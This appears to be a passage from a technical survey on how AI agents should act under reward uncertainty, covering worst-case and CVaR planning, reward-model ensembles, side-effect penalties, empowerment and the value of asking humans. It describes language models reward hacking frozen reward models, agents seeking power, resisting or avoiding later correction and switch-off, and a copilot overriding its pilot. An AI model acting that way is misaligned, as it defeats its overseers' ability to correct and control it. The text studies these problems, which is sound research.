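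The harder versions had no feature for lava. The robot saw 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the hidden terrain type. The designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot about lava. In one version, the designer fitted a reward directly to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples. The results were much like those with ready-made features. Many weightings of the 50 numbers fit the three familiar terrains equally well but give lava different rewards, so at least one sample usually gave it a low reward.

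In the other version, the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and then based the reward on those labels. All the robots did worse. The classifier had no label for lava, so there was a good chance it would label at least one lava square as the target. The cautious robot still entered lava less often than the literal one, but its advantage was smaller because the classifier had discarded much of the evidence that the lava squares were unfamiliar.

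These results show that the method can make a robot avoid terrain that nobody mentioned. They give little evidence of how much the caution hurts the robot's performance on its task, because the researchers counted only visits to lava, and a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared two ways to take the worst case. The robot can pick one worst set of weights for the whole route, or a different one at each step:

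whole route: choose ξ to maximise minᵢ wᵢ·φ(ξ)

each step: choose ξ to maximise Σₜ minᵢ wᵢ·φ(sₜ)

Suppose one sample gives sand a weight of −10 and mud a weight of 0, and another swaps the two weights. A route with one square of each has a return of −10 under either sample. Taking the minimum at each step gives −20, which is lower than the route's return under either sample.

This exaggerated caution nevertheless worked much better in their tests, probably because the robot had only a limited number of samples. If each sample has a 10% chance of marking sand as dangerous and an independent 10% chance of marking mud as dangerous, 20 samples have an 88% chance of including one that warns about sand, but only an 18% chance of including one that warns about both. Planning for the whole route needs a single sample that warns about both, while planning step by step can combine warnings from different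 samples.

### Where the zero is

The appendix to the Lavaland paper describes another problem with most of these rules. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary. For example, a designer could measure height from the floor or from sea level. Moving the zero adds the same amount to every plan's return under a given set of weights, so it never changes which plan is best for those weights. But the amount differs from one set of weights to another, which can reverse a cautious robot's choice.

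Suppose the robot in the garden can only dig up the plants or mow the lawn. If we shift each owner's rewards so that mowing scores zero, digging scores −18, 6 or 10. Its worst case is −18, so the cautious robot mows. If we shift them so that digging scores zero instead, mowing scores 18, −6 or −10. Its worst case is −10, so the cautious robot digs. The three owners' preferences are the same in both versions. Digging is better by 4.4 on average in both, so an expected-value robot digs either way.

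In general, a worst-case robot chooses the option whose features are zero unless the other option is better under every sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three ways to choose the zero:

- They set the features of the starting state to zero, so that the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure.
- They set the average features of the robot's behaviour in training to zero, so that it tends to do what it did there.
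- They compared each route with all the other possible routes, by subtracting cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ from its return under the weights wᵢ.

The training average worked best. The researchers think this was because the test maps resembled the training map, so the robot could usually find a route like the ones it had taken before. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation. A robot in a very different place may be unable to do what it did in training, and staying put is a poor default for a car on a motorway.

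Minimax regret avoids the problem because it measures each plan against the best available plan under the same weights, so any shift in the returns cancels out. In effect, the best available return serves as the zero, and it can change when a plan is no longer available. This is why the gardening robot's choice changed when it lost its spade.

### Balancing the average against the worst cases

*Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) describes another weakness of pure worst-case planning, in the case of robots that learn by watching people. Unless the size of the reward weights is limited, the possible loss has no upper bound. If their absolute values must sum to 1, the worst case puts all the weight on the feature where the robot's behaviour differs most from the person's, even if the demonstrations make that reward very unlikely.

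They instead sample rewards from the posterior, calculate the robot's loss under each, and use a high quantile of those losses, such as the 95th percentile. They also account for sampling error. With 1,000 independent samples, the 95th percentile is roughly the 950th smallest loss, but the robot should use the 961st to have 95% confidence in its bound.

Planning to optimise a quantile is NP-hard, however, and the quantile ignores everything beyond it. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore use CVaR and combine it with the mean:

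maximise λ × E[return] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[return]

Setting λ to 1 gives the expected-value rule, and setting it to 0 gives pure CVaR. The method, known as BROIL, is fast because a policy's return under each sampled reward is a weighted sum of the policy's visit counts, which makes the problem a linear program. Solving a grid world with 3,600 states took about two minutes on a laptop.

In their first test, the agent has only a prior. A factory can replace a machine's parts at a roughly known cost or do nothing and risk damage. Doing nothing costs little on average, but its cost has a long tail that grows as the machine ages through four stages. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and computed CVaR over the worst 1%. With λ at 1, the agent never replaced anything. With λ at 0, it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always did so in the fourth. Intermediate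 values greatly improved CVaR while slightly lowering expected return. However, the worst 1% contains only 20 reward functions, so results at the cautious end of this range depend on very few draws.

The policy that replaces parts only some of the time is a hedge, which an expected-value agent never needs. Suppose the office-supplies robot from earlier can make only 90 paperclips or 90 staples. Either batch could be worthless, so the worst case for each is 0. Choosing by coin toss has an expected worth of 45 for every possible owner, so a worst-case robot prefers it. The owner gets a mixture if the robot tosses a coin every day. If it makes only one batch, the toss improves the robot's score, but an owner who has no use for staples still has an even chance of getting only staples.

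In their second test, Brown and colleagues gave the robot one demonstration in which a person stayed on white squares and avoided red ones. The robot then had to navigate from a part of the grid that the demonstration didn't cover. If it measured risk by how much worse it might do than the demonstrator, its most cautious policy avoided red completely. If it measured risk by its total return, its most cautious policy took a shortcut across a red square, because white squares might also carry a penalty and the longer route crossed more of them. A later paper, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), extended the method to problems too large for linear programming.

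Bajgar and colleagues give a simpler illustration in their 2026 paper on QVIRL. A robot can reach its goal by crossing a tile whose reward it doesn't know or by going round. The tile's reward has a prior mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10, and the robot has seen one demonstration, which would make sense whether the tile was good or bad. Under the posterior mean, crossing scores 8.0 and going round scores 5.2, so the robot crosses. If it subtracts two standard deviations, crossing scores 2.7, so it goes round. The switch comes at a little over one standard deviation, so the choice of multiple determines the route.

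The same paper also compares, in 100 random grid worlds, policies that maximise the mean with policies that maximise CVaR over the worst tenth of cases. It uses QVIRL and a slower method that samples accurately from the posterior. Random actions score 0, and the best possible return under the true reward scores 100. The last two columns average over the accurate posterior, so they can exceed 100.

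| Policy | True reward | Posterior average | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate posterior, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Accurate posterior, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| Optimal for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

With an accurate posterior, caution lowered the average score by about four points and raised the worst-tenth score by about two. With QVIRL's approximation, it lowered the average by 17 points and raised the worst-tenth score by less than one, well within the margin of error. A risk-averse rule depends on the tails of the distribution, which are the hardest part to approximate. The worst-tenth score can also be misleading. The best possible policy (last row) scores very badly on it because it freely enters states that were good but that the demonstrations left uncertain.

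### Mud and a pessimistic prior

It can be hard to tell whether a robot avoids something because of its decision rule or its prior. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, tested a cautious rule on a simulated ground vehicle. A person drove the vehicle through a mud-free area of a village, keeping to the asphalt and avoiding grass. The vehicle then had to follow three routes with mud. If it was too uncertain about a terrain's weight, it was supposed to use the lowest allowed value, −2, and otherwise it used the posterior mean.

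With a standard method that learned a single reward function, 31%, 17% and 90% of the three routes ran through mud. The new method reduced these shares to 21%, 0% and 0% with a uniform prior, and to 6%, 0% and 0% with a more informative prior. On the second route, avoiding the mud made the path over 60% longer.

The cautious rule never took effect, because Ellis and colleagues set the threshold at 99% of the maximum entropy and the most uncertain weight reached only 98.1%. The vehicle therefore used posterior means throughout, as an expected-value agent would. Under the uniform prior, mud had a mean weight of −0.69, largely because the allowed values ran from −2 to 1. In the standard method, mud kept its starting weight of 0, which was better than the weight for grass.

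The experiment supports giving unfamiliar terrain a negative mean, but it doesn't test the risk-averse rule. According to the paper, a threshold of 95% would have given both mud and grass a weight of −2 under the uniform prior. The vehicle would then have had no reason to prefer the grass it had some information about to the mud it had never encountered.

### Training language models against a frozen reward model

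Developers of language models face the same problem on a much larger scale. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. In the simplest version, the developers then freeze the reward model and train the language model to produce answers that score highly. From then on, training depends on what people want only through the frozen scores. If the reward model makes mistakes, the language model may learn to exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking.

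One defence against reward hacking is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Developers can use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that such ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate some kinds of it, because every model in the ensemble made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their models had different random seeds from the start of pretraining than when they differed only in the final stage of training.

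Later work has mostly tried to make ensembles more diverse or reduce the compute they need. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) cites the 2023 finding that ensembles are not enough and proposes a method that doesn't need several reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews earlier methods, including ensembles that share one large network and differ only in their final layers, and others that average the parameters of several models into one. Sharing more of the network saves compute, but given what Eisenstein and colleagues found about pretraining seeds, the models probably also share more of their errors.

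*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains this formally. If the average of the reward models converges to the true reward as the ensemble grows, the policy converges to the one best aligned with that reward, at a rate the paper proves. If all the models share a bias, adding more models still makes the result more stable, but the policy converges to the one best aligned with the biased average.

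The formula for correlated weights shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the error of each reward model has variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The average of n models then has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the correlation ρ between the models' errors is 0.5, averaging ten models reduces the error variance only to 0.55σ², and adding more models can't reduce it below 0.5σ². A penalty for disagreement doesn't solve this problem, because disagreement reflects only the part of the error that the models don't share. With ρ at 0.9, the standard deviation between models is about 0.32σ, but the standard deviation of the average's error is at least about 0.95σ. A developer who subtracts one standard deviation of disagreement therefore allows for only a third of the likely error.

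Suppose the people who compared the answers tended to prefer long ones, even when the extra length added nothing. Every reward model trained on their choices will learn to reward length and will give a padded answer a very high score. Because the scores agree, a rule that penalises disagreement will treat the padded answer as safe.

### The optimiser's curse

Even without a shared bias, an agent that picks the option with the highest estimate will usually overestimate that option's value. Suppose 100 actions all have a true value of zero, and the agent's estimate of each is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average, but the true value of that action is still zero. This happens because the agent tends to choose an action whose value it has overestimated by chance. The effect is called the optimiser's curse, and it gets worse as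 the agent considers more options.

It is tempting to fix this by subtracting a few standard deviations from every estimate. But the standard remedy is Bayesian shrinkage, which moves each estimate towards what the agent expected before it saw the evidence. If true values have a mean of m and a variance of τ², and an estimate x has an error variance of σ², the posterior mean is

m + (x − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²), if both distributions are normal.

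Suppose m is 0 and τ is 1. An estimate of 3 with an error of 1 shrinks to 1.5, and an estimate of 4 with an error of 2 shrinks to 0.8, so the agent picks the action with the lower but more reliable estimate. The agent is only maximising expected value after correcting its estimates, although its choice looks risk-averse. If its prior and its model of the errors are right, the action it picks will on average be worth what it expects, however many actions it compared.

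Shrinkage and risk aversion lead to different choices when the typical option is good. Suppose m is 10, and the agent estimates action A at 9 with an error of 1 and action B at 8 with an error of 2. These estimates shrink to 9.5 and 9.6, so the agent should choose B, the less certain action. Subtracting one standard deviation from the raw estimates instead gives 8 and 6, which favours A. If all the errors are equally large, shrinkage makes the agent's expectations more realistic but doesn't change the ranking.

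The remedy depends on having the right prior, so it doesn't protect an agent whose reward function is systematically wrong. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked at how often this causes trouble in small artificial environments. They trained agents on proxy rewards that differed from the true reward by varying amounts, and increased the optimisation pressure step by step. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return rose at first and then fell. They propose stopping training early or, if the designers are unsure about the true reward, maximising the worst-case reward.

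### Should a robot be risk-averse at all?

The clearest objection to these rules is that they make a robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava. If an unfamiliar object is equally likely to be worth 100 or −10, its expected value is 45, but a robot that plans for the worst case leaves it alone. Caution can also be dangerous. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car so cautious that it never merges onto a busy highway.

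Supporters can reply that the degree of caution should depend on the job. A car that sees an unknown object on the road should slow down or change lanes, while a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the carpet can carry on. BROIL lets designers adjust the degree of caution through λ and the share of bad cases that counts. But an agent without feedback can't find out whether its owner would have chosen different values.

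Sometimes a programmer sets the level of caution by accident, through the number of samples the robot draws. If a weight has a normal prior, the lowest of ten samples is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. The lowest of 100 is about 2.5 below, and the lowest of 10,000 about 3.9. A robot that plans for the worst sample therefore becomes more cautious when a faster computer lets it draw more of them. CVaR is less prone to this because its estimate converges as the number of samples grows.

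Rohin Shah tends to think that risk aversion is unnecessary in principle because other mechanisms bring the same benefits, though designers might still want it as a safety margin. One such mechanism is the value of information, which already gives an uncertain agent a reason to ask before it acts. Another is correcting for the optimiser's curse.

Shah's argument is persuasive for an agent that can still learn. An agent without feedback has only its prior and corrections such as shrinkage, so for that agent the argument depends on whether its designers can put the necessary caution into the prior.

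For CVaR, designers can produce the same behaviour in any single decision by changing an expected-value robot's prior. A robot that maximises the average of the worst 20% behaves like an expected-value robot whose prior makes the worst candidates up to five times as likely. In the garden, this changes the probabilities to 50% for an owner who treasures the plants, 50% for one who doesn't care, and zero for one who hates them. An expected-value robot with these beliefs would also move the plants to pots. But which candidates are worst depends on the options, so a different decision may need a different prior. A robot that uses CVaR adjusts automatically, whereas the designers would have to anticipate every decision to build the adjustments into one fixed prior.

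If the prior is accurate and the rewards reflect how bad each outcome really is, this distortion only makes the robot's choices worse on average. The case for a risk-averse rule is that designers can seldom be sure of either. The rule helps most when they have roughly the right candidate rewards but the wrong probabilities, since a plan that does reasonably well under every candidate will still do reasonably well. It can't help if the true reward is missing and the other candidates happen to agree. Brown and colleagues therefore warn that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety, because it makes a policy robust only to the uncertainty in the agent's own distribution.

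## Keeping options open when a correction may come later

Flexibility is useful to a robot only if someone may correct it later. When a correction is possible, a robot that maximizes expected value will give up some reward now to keep its options open.

Suppose a robot looks after a house while its owner travels. The owner wants the spare room turned into either a workshop (probability 0.6) or a nursery (probability 0.4), and the robot can't undo a conversion. The room is worth 1 a day if converted to the right kind, 0 if converted to the wrong kind, and 0.5 if left as storage space. At some point the owner will call and say which room they want. The robot can't call first, can't affect when the call comes, and learns nothing from the silence.

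With a discount factor of 0.9, a workshop built now is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 on average. If the owner never calls, leaving the room alone is worth only 5, so the robot should build the workshop. But if the owner does call, a robot that has left the room alone can build the right one and earn 1 a day from the next day on, while a robot that has built the workshop has to keep it.

### Before and after the answer

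Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, calls a problem of this kind a delayed specification assistance game. The third chapter of this thesis, which Turner and colleagues also published as a paper, works out what the agent should do before it hears the true reward. Theorem 3.7 splits the expected return into two parts:

(1 − γ) E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ POWER(sₜ)]

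Here R̄ is the mean reward, t is the random step at which the revelation comes, and s₀ to sₜ are the states the agent visits up to then. The factor 1 − γ rescales returns so that a reward of 1 at every step forever counts as 1. POWER measures how well the agent could pursue the whole range of candidate rewards from a given state:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the best possible return from s under one candidate reward R, and the average runs over all the candidates. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change what it earns there. In the example, the untouched room has a POWER of 1, since the robot could earn 1 a day whichever room the owner wanted. The finished workshop has a POWER of 0.6.

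Until the agent learns the true reward, it is in the same position as an agent without feedback, so its expected return over that period depends only on the mean reward. Once it learns the reward, it can follow the best policy for it, so its expected return from then on is the average of the best returns under each candidate reward.

The factor γᵗ⁺¹ shrinks the second part as the revelation moves further into the future. As the delay goes to infinity, the second part vanishes, and the agent can't do better than maximise the mean reward. An agent with no discounting (γ = 1) cares only about the POWER it will have at the revelation.

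Theorem 3.9 turns this into a problem that a computer can solve with standard methods. It assumes that the agent has the same probability p of learning the true reward at every step. Until that happens, the agent should act as if it were in an ordinary MDP with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) R̄(s) + p E[V*(s)]

and a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. With probability p the answer comes now, and the agent collects the average best return from where it stands. Otherwise it collects the mean reward and carries on. The discount factor is lower than γ because each step may be the last one in the dark. Without this result, the agent would face a partially observable problem, and those are PSPACE-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The designers still have to compute V* for many candidate rewards, which may itself be a lot of work.

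### How long the robot should wait

For the untouched room, R̄ is 0.5 and V* is 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5 under either candidate. So R′ is 0.5(1 − p) + 9.5p = 0.5 + 9p, and earning that at every step with a discount factor of 0.9(1 − p) is worth

(0.5 + 9p)/(0.1 + 0.9p).

The workshop is worth 6 whatever p is.

| Chance of a call each day | Average wait in days | Worth of leaving the room alone |
|---|---|---|
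| 0 | Never | 5.00 |
| 1% | 100 | 5.41 |
| 2.8% | 36 | 6.00 |
| 5% | 20 | 6.55 |
| 10% | 10 | 7.37 |
| 50% | 2 | 9.09 |

The robot should wait if p is above 1/36 (about 2.8%). When p is zero, R′ equals the mean reward, the discount factor is 0.9, and the robot builds the workshop immediately.

The robot would accept an average wait of 35 days, even though a reward 35 days away is worth only 2.5% of a reward today, because the call may come much earlier than average. Even at p = 1/36, there is about a 25% chance that it comes within ten days. If the owner were certain to call after a fixed number of days, waiting would be worthwhile only if that number were 15 or less.

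Turner recommends a constant p when the designers know only the average time to a correction, because this choice assumes the least about the timing. With a constant p, the best policy also doesn't need to track how long the agent has waited. But this assumption can change what the agent should do. If the average is 30 days, a robot with a constant p should leave the room alone, while a robot that expects the call on exactly day 30 should start building.

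The threshold also depends on the discount factor and the prior. With a discount factor of 0.99, the robot should wait even if the chance of a call is only 0.26% a day. If it is 90% sure that the owner wants a workshop, it should wait only if the daily chance of a call is above 44%.

### Penalties for side effects

Researchers had already built agents that keep options open, though for a different reason. They wanted a robot to finish a task without breaking things that the designer forgot to mention. In attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner presents in the first chapter of the thesis, the agent gets a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals:

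R(s, a) − λ × average of |Q*ᵢ(s, a) − Q*ᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Each Q*ᵢ is the best return for one auxiliary reward function, and the designers can draw these functions at random. A robot that smashes a vase becomes worse at every goal that involves the vase, so it receives a penalty even though nobody told it about vases.

Turner shows that the delayed specification game has a form similar to AUP. The agent can maximise the mean reward minus a penalty for any loss in its average best return, compared with where a default policy, such as doing nothing, would have left it. The weight on this penalty is p/(1 − p), the odds of hearing the true reward at any given step. The weight falls to zero along with p, so the agent is least careful when no correction is coming. Turner mistakenly writes in one passage that the weight grows without limit as p falls to zero. The match with AUP is only partial.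 AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, and Turner has not derived it as a solution to the game.

Relative reachability, another method, penalises the agent only for making states harder to reach. If the agent now needs n steps to reach some state and would have needed n′ steps by default, the penalty for that state is γⁿ′ − γⁿ, or zero if the agent is no worse off. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives much the same penalty from the idea that someone may give the agent a second task in the same environment. The agent earns extra reward for how quickly it could reach a randomly chosen goal state. Turner notes that this is roughly a special case of Theorem 3.9, with a prior that treats every state as equally likely to be the one the person wants.

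Rewarding an agent for its future options can make it meddle. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can't complete any future task that involves it, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. To prevent this, the researchers simulate a reference agent that has followed the default policy from the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached that task's goal. The researchers prove that this removes any incentive to meddle in deterministic environments.

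The table gives the average number of times per episode that each agent took the sushi or caused a side effect, such as breaking a vase or pushing a box where nobody could retrieve it.

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
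| Future tasks, with default policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The agent designed to preserve its ability to return to the start did badly on tasks with boxes, because the task itself made a return impossible. Since no route could preserve that ability, the agent took the shortest one. The exact version of the future-task method ran out of memory with three boxes, and the neural network that replaced it was less reliable.

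The default policy has less effect in Turner's formula than it does here. The agent can't change where the default policy would have led, so subtracting that value never changes which policy is best. An agent that solved the delayed specification game exactly, with a uniform prior over goal states, would therefore take the sushi too. The problem is the prior, under which a world with an uneaten dish and a hungry customer is as likely as any other to be what people want. If the prior reflected the fact that people order food to eat it, the mean reward would favour leaving the dish alone.

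Designers who use a default policy also have to decide when it starts. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. If the default policy restarts from the current situation at each step, once the door is open the vase breaks by default, and the agent has no reason to close the door. If the default policy runs from the beginning, when the door was shut, leaving the door open counts as a side effect.

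### Two gridworld tests

Turner tested AUP by correcting agents partway through their work. In a small grid called Options, the short route to the goal irreversibly pushes a crate into a corner. In another, called Damage, a person paces back and forth across the agent's path. One agent maximised only the reward for reaching the goal, and the other also had the AUP penalty, with 20 random auxiliary rewards and λ set to 0.01. After ten steps, Turner scored each agent on what it had earned under a hidden true reward, plus the best return it could still achieve.

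| Hidden true reward | AUP's advantage in Options | AUP's advantage in Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random, average of 1,000 | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Random, median | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Random, share of cases where AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| Reach the goal, −2 for the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite | −2 | −20 |

The last two rows show the benefit of keeping options open. The ordinary agent caused the side effect and lost nearly all it could, since a penalty of 2 at every step forever adds up to 500 with Turner's discount factor of 0.996. When the true reward was reversed, making the side effect desirable, the AUP agent lost very little. It could still push the crate into the corner after the correction, whereas the ordinary agent could never get the crate out.

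The results for random rewards are weaker. An average advantage of 15.59 is modest, since a reward of 1 at every step would be worth about 250. Turner also drew the hidden rewards from the same distribution as AUP's auxiliary rewards, which should have favoured AUP, but AUP won only about half the time in Damage. Turner doesn't know why the two grids differ.

Another result suggests that these grids are too simple to show the differences between penalties. Turner and colleagues tried the AUP formula without the absolute value. As written, that version rewards the agent for losing abilities, but it led to exactly the same behaviour before the correction.

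### An agent with too many options

Turner also raises an objection to having an agent preserve its own options. Money, tools and access help with almost any goal, and so does preventing people from switching the agent off. Suppose the reward of each final state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one state expects a reward of 1/2, while one that can choose between two expects 2/3, and one that can choose among nine expects 0.9. Under a prior like this, the agent always gains from having more options, including ones it takes from people. Turner warns that an agent sharing an environment with people may prevent them from correcting it.

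The model leaves out this danger by assuming that the agent can't affect when the revelation comes. If the house robot knew that it could, it would try to make the call more likely by staying near the phone, since raising p from 5% to 10% raises the value of waiting from 6.55 to 7.37.

That is reassuring only until the owner calls, because the agent in Turner's game treats the reward function it hears as complete and correct. It therefore has no reason to accept a second correction. If the owner forgot to mention something, the agent will pursue the flawed reward with all the money, tools and access it gathered while waiting.

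### Preserving the person's options instead

An agent can try to keep the person's options open. This makes sense even if nobody will ever correct the agent, because the person may still come back and deal with the results. A gardening robot that moves unfamiliar plants into pots leaves its owner free to replant them or throw them away.

The usual measure of a person's options is empowerment, the greatest possible mutual information between the person's actions and the state of the world some steps later. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Someone who can reach eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, or 2 bits if a fallen shelf blocks four of them. To raise a person's empowerment, an assistant needs to know what the person can do, but it doesn't need a prior over what they want.

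Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, compared this approach with assistants that infer a person's goal. They simulated a person trapped by four heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. When an assistant inferred the goal from two possibilities that included the true one, the person reached it in all 100 trials. The success rate fell to 55% when neither possibility was the true goal, and to 50% when the assistant considered every square as a possible goal. Sometimes the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence. The assistant that maximised empowerment succeeded every time, though the person took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the goal-inferring assistant's two possibilities included the true goal.

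Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of a computer copilot that couldn't see the landing site. They succeeded 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that also got a bonus for a rough measure of empowerment. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, since a spacecraft in the air has more places to go than one on the ground.

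The hovering copilot illustrates a general problem: people often want to use up their options. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have fewer choices of holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to hinder them.

Myers and colleagues measure the influence that a person's actual behaviour has on the future, rather than the most influence any behaviour could have. They prove that, for a long enough horizon, the square root of this influence is at most a constant times the person's average reward. Increasing this influence therefore raises a lower bound on that average. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, that the person chooses according to the Boltzmann model, and that every state is reachable. Because the bound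 applies to an average over goals, a person with one particular goal may still be worse off.

They tested the method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players took the place of the person. The table shows the average reward.

| Kitchen | Myers and colleagues | Inferring the reward | Method of Du and colleagues | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
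| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new empowerment method did better than the alternatives in every kitchen, but the alternatives were weak. In the cramped room, reward inference did much worse than acting at random, so these results are little evidence of how empowerment compares with reward inference that works.

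In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write only the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. The assistant learned to continue a text only as far as a language model assigned the continuation a high probability, which required no human ratings. In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to an untrained one limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. The programmers accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. It also made fewer and shorter suggestions, so some programmers may have preferred it simply because it interrupted them less.

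Empowering one person can also take options away from others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help only the user in 400 random grid layouts that also contained a bystander. In some layouts, the bystander ended up with less influence than if the assistant had acted at random. Depending on what the assistant could do, this happened in 27% to 56% of layouts when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and in 49% to 96% when it inferred the user's goal. The 96% came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps.

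Yang and colleagues then tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Of 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned significantly less reward, and the method does not determine how much weight each person should get.

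Two further papers try to build an objective for many people. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) replaces mutual information with a direct measure of how wide a range of goals people can attain. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) uses social choice theory to combine the power of different individuals into one objective. It argues that an agent with this objective would let people correct it without a separate rule, because the ability to correct the agent is part of the power it tries to preserve. If that is right, the agent would still have a reason to accept corrections after the first, unlike the agent in Turner's game.

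## What a question to the human would be worth

The robot that looked after the spare room could only wait for its owner to call. If it could phone the owner itself, it would know which room to build before it started, and its expected return would rise from 6 to 10. The call would be worth making unless the lost time or irritation outweighed that gain of 4. The same calculation shows how much expected return any agent loses when it has to act without feedback.

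### Perfect information and a single answer

The value of perfect information is the most that any amount of asking could add. It compares an agent that learns θ before acting with one that has to act on its prior:

value of perfect information = E[V*(θ)] − max J(π)

The maximum is over all policies π, and J(π) is the return of π averaged over the prior. The difference is also the expected regret of an agent that cannot ask the human.

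In the office-supplies example, a robot with a uniform prior over θ from 0 to 1 makes the mixed batch, worth 50. If it knew θ, it would make a single-item batch eight times out of nine, worth 70 on average, and the mixed batch otherwise. The overall average would be 67.8, so perfect information is worth 17.8.

A single yes-or-no question gets the robot almost all of this. Suppose it asks whether θ is above one half, which amounts to asking whether the owner prefers paperclips to staples. If the answer is yes, the mean of θ becomes 3/4 and 90 paperclips are worth 67.5. If the answer is no, 90 staples are worth the same. The question is therefore worth 17.5. In general, the value of a question is

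Σ P(answer) × max E[return of π | answer] − max J(π).

A question to the human can't have negative value if the agent's prior and its model of the human's answers are right, because the agent can always ignore the answer.

If the robot's prior is instead uniform from 0.4 to 0.6, the mean is still 1/2, so it still makes the mixed batch. But perfect information would now raise its average only to 50.9, and asking whether θ is above one half would add nothing. After a yes, the mean of θ is 0.55 and 90 paperclips are worth 49.5, so the robot makes the mixed batch anyway. The narrower prior therefore makes an answer worth much less, even though it doesn't change what the robot does when it can't ask.

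But a wide prior doesn't guarantee that asking is worthwhile. Perfect information is worth nothing to the robot that saw the human make two staples, even though its prior is wider than 0.4 to 0.6.

An answer is also worth more the longer the system must act afterwards without further feedback. If the factory runs for 100 days and θ stays the same, the question that was worth 17.5 for one batch is worth 1,750.

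### Choosing what to ask

Most methods for choosing questions maximise information gain, the same quantity that Cohen used to predict when an agent would be cautious. For a single question it can be written as

H(answer) − E[H(answer | θ)],

where H is entropy. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer. The second is low when the person, knowing their own θ, would answer without hesitation.

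Other methods calculate how much the answer should improve the robot's decision, as in the sums above. A third approach suits robots that follow the minimax regret rule from the garden example. It looks for the question that most reduces the largest possible regret, whichever answer comes back. The three measures can disagree:

| Prior on θ | Question | Information gain | Rise in expected worth | Largest regret, before and after |
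|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Is θ above 1/2? | 1 bit | 17.5 | 40, then 5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Is θ above 1/2? | 1 bit | 0 | 4, then 4 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Is θ above 5/9? | 0.76 bits | 0.44 | 4, then 4 |

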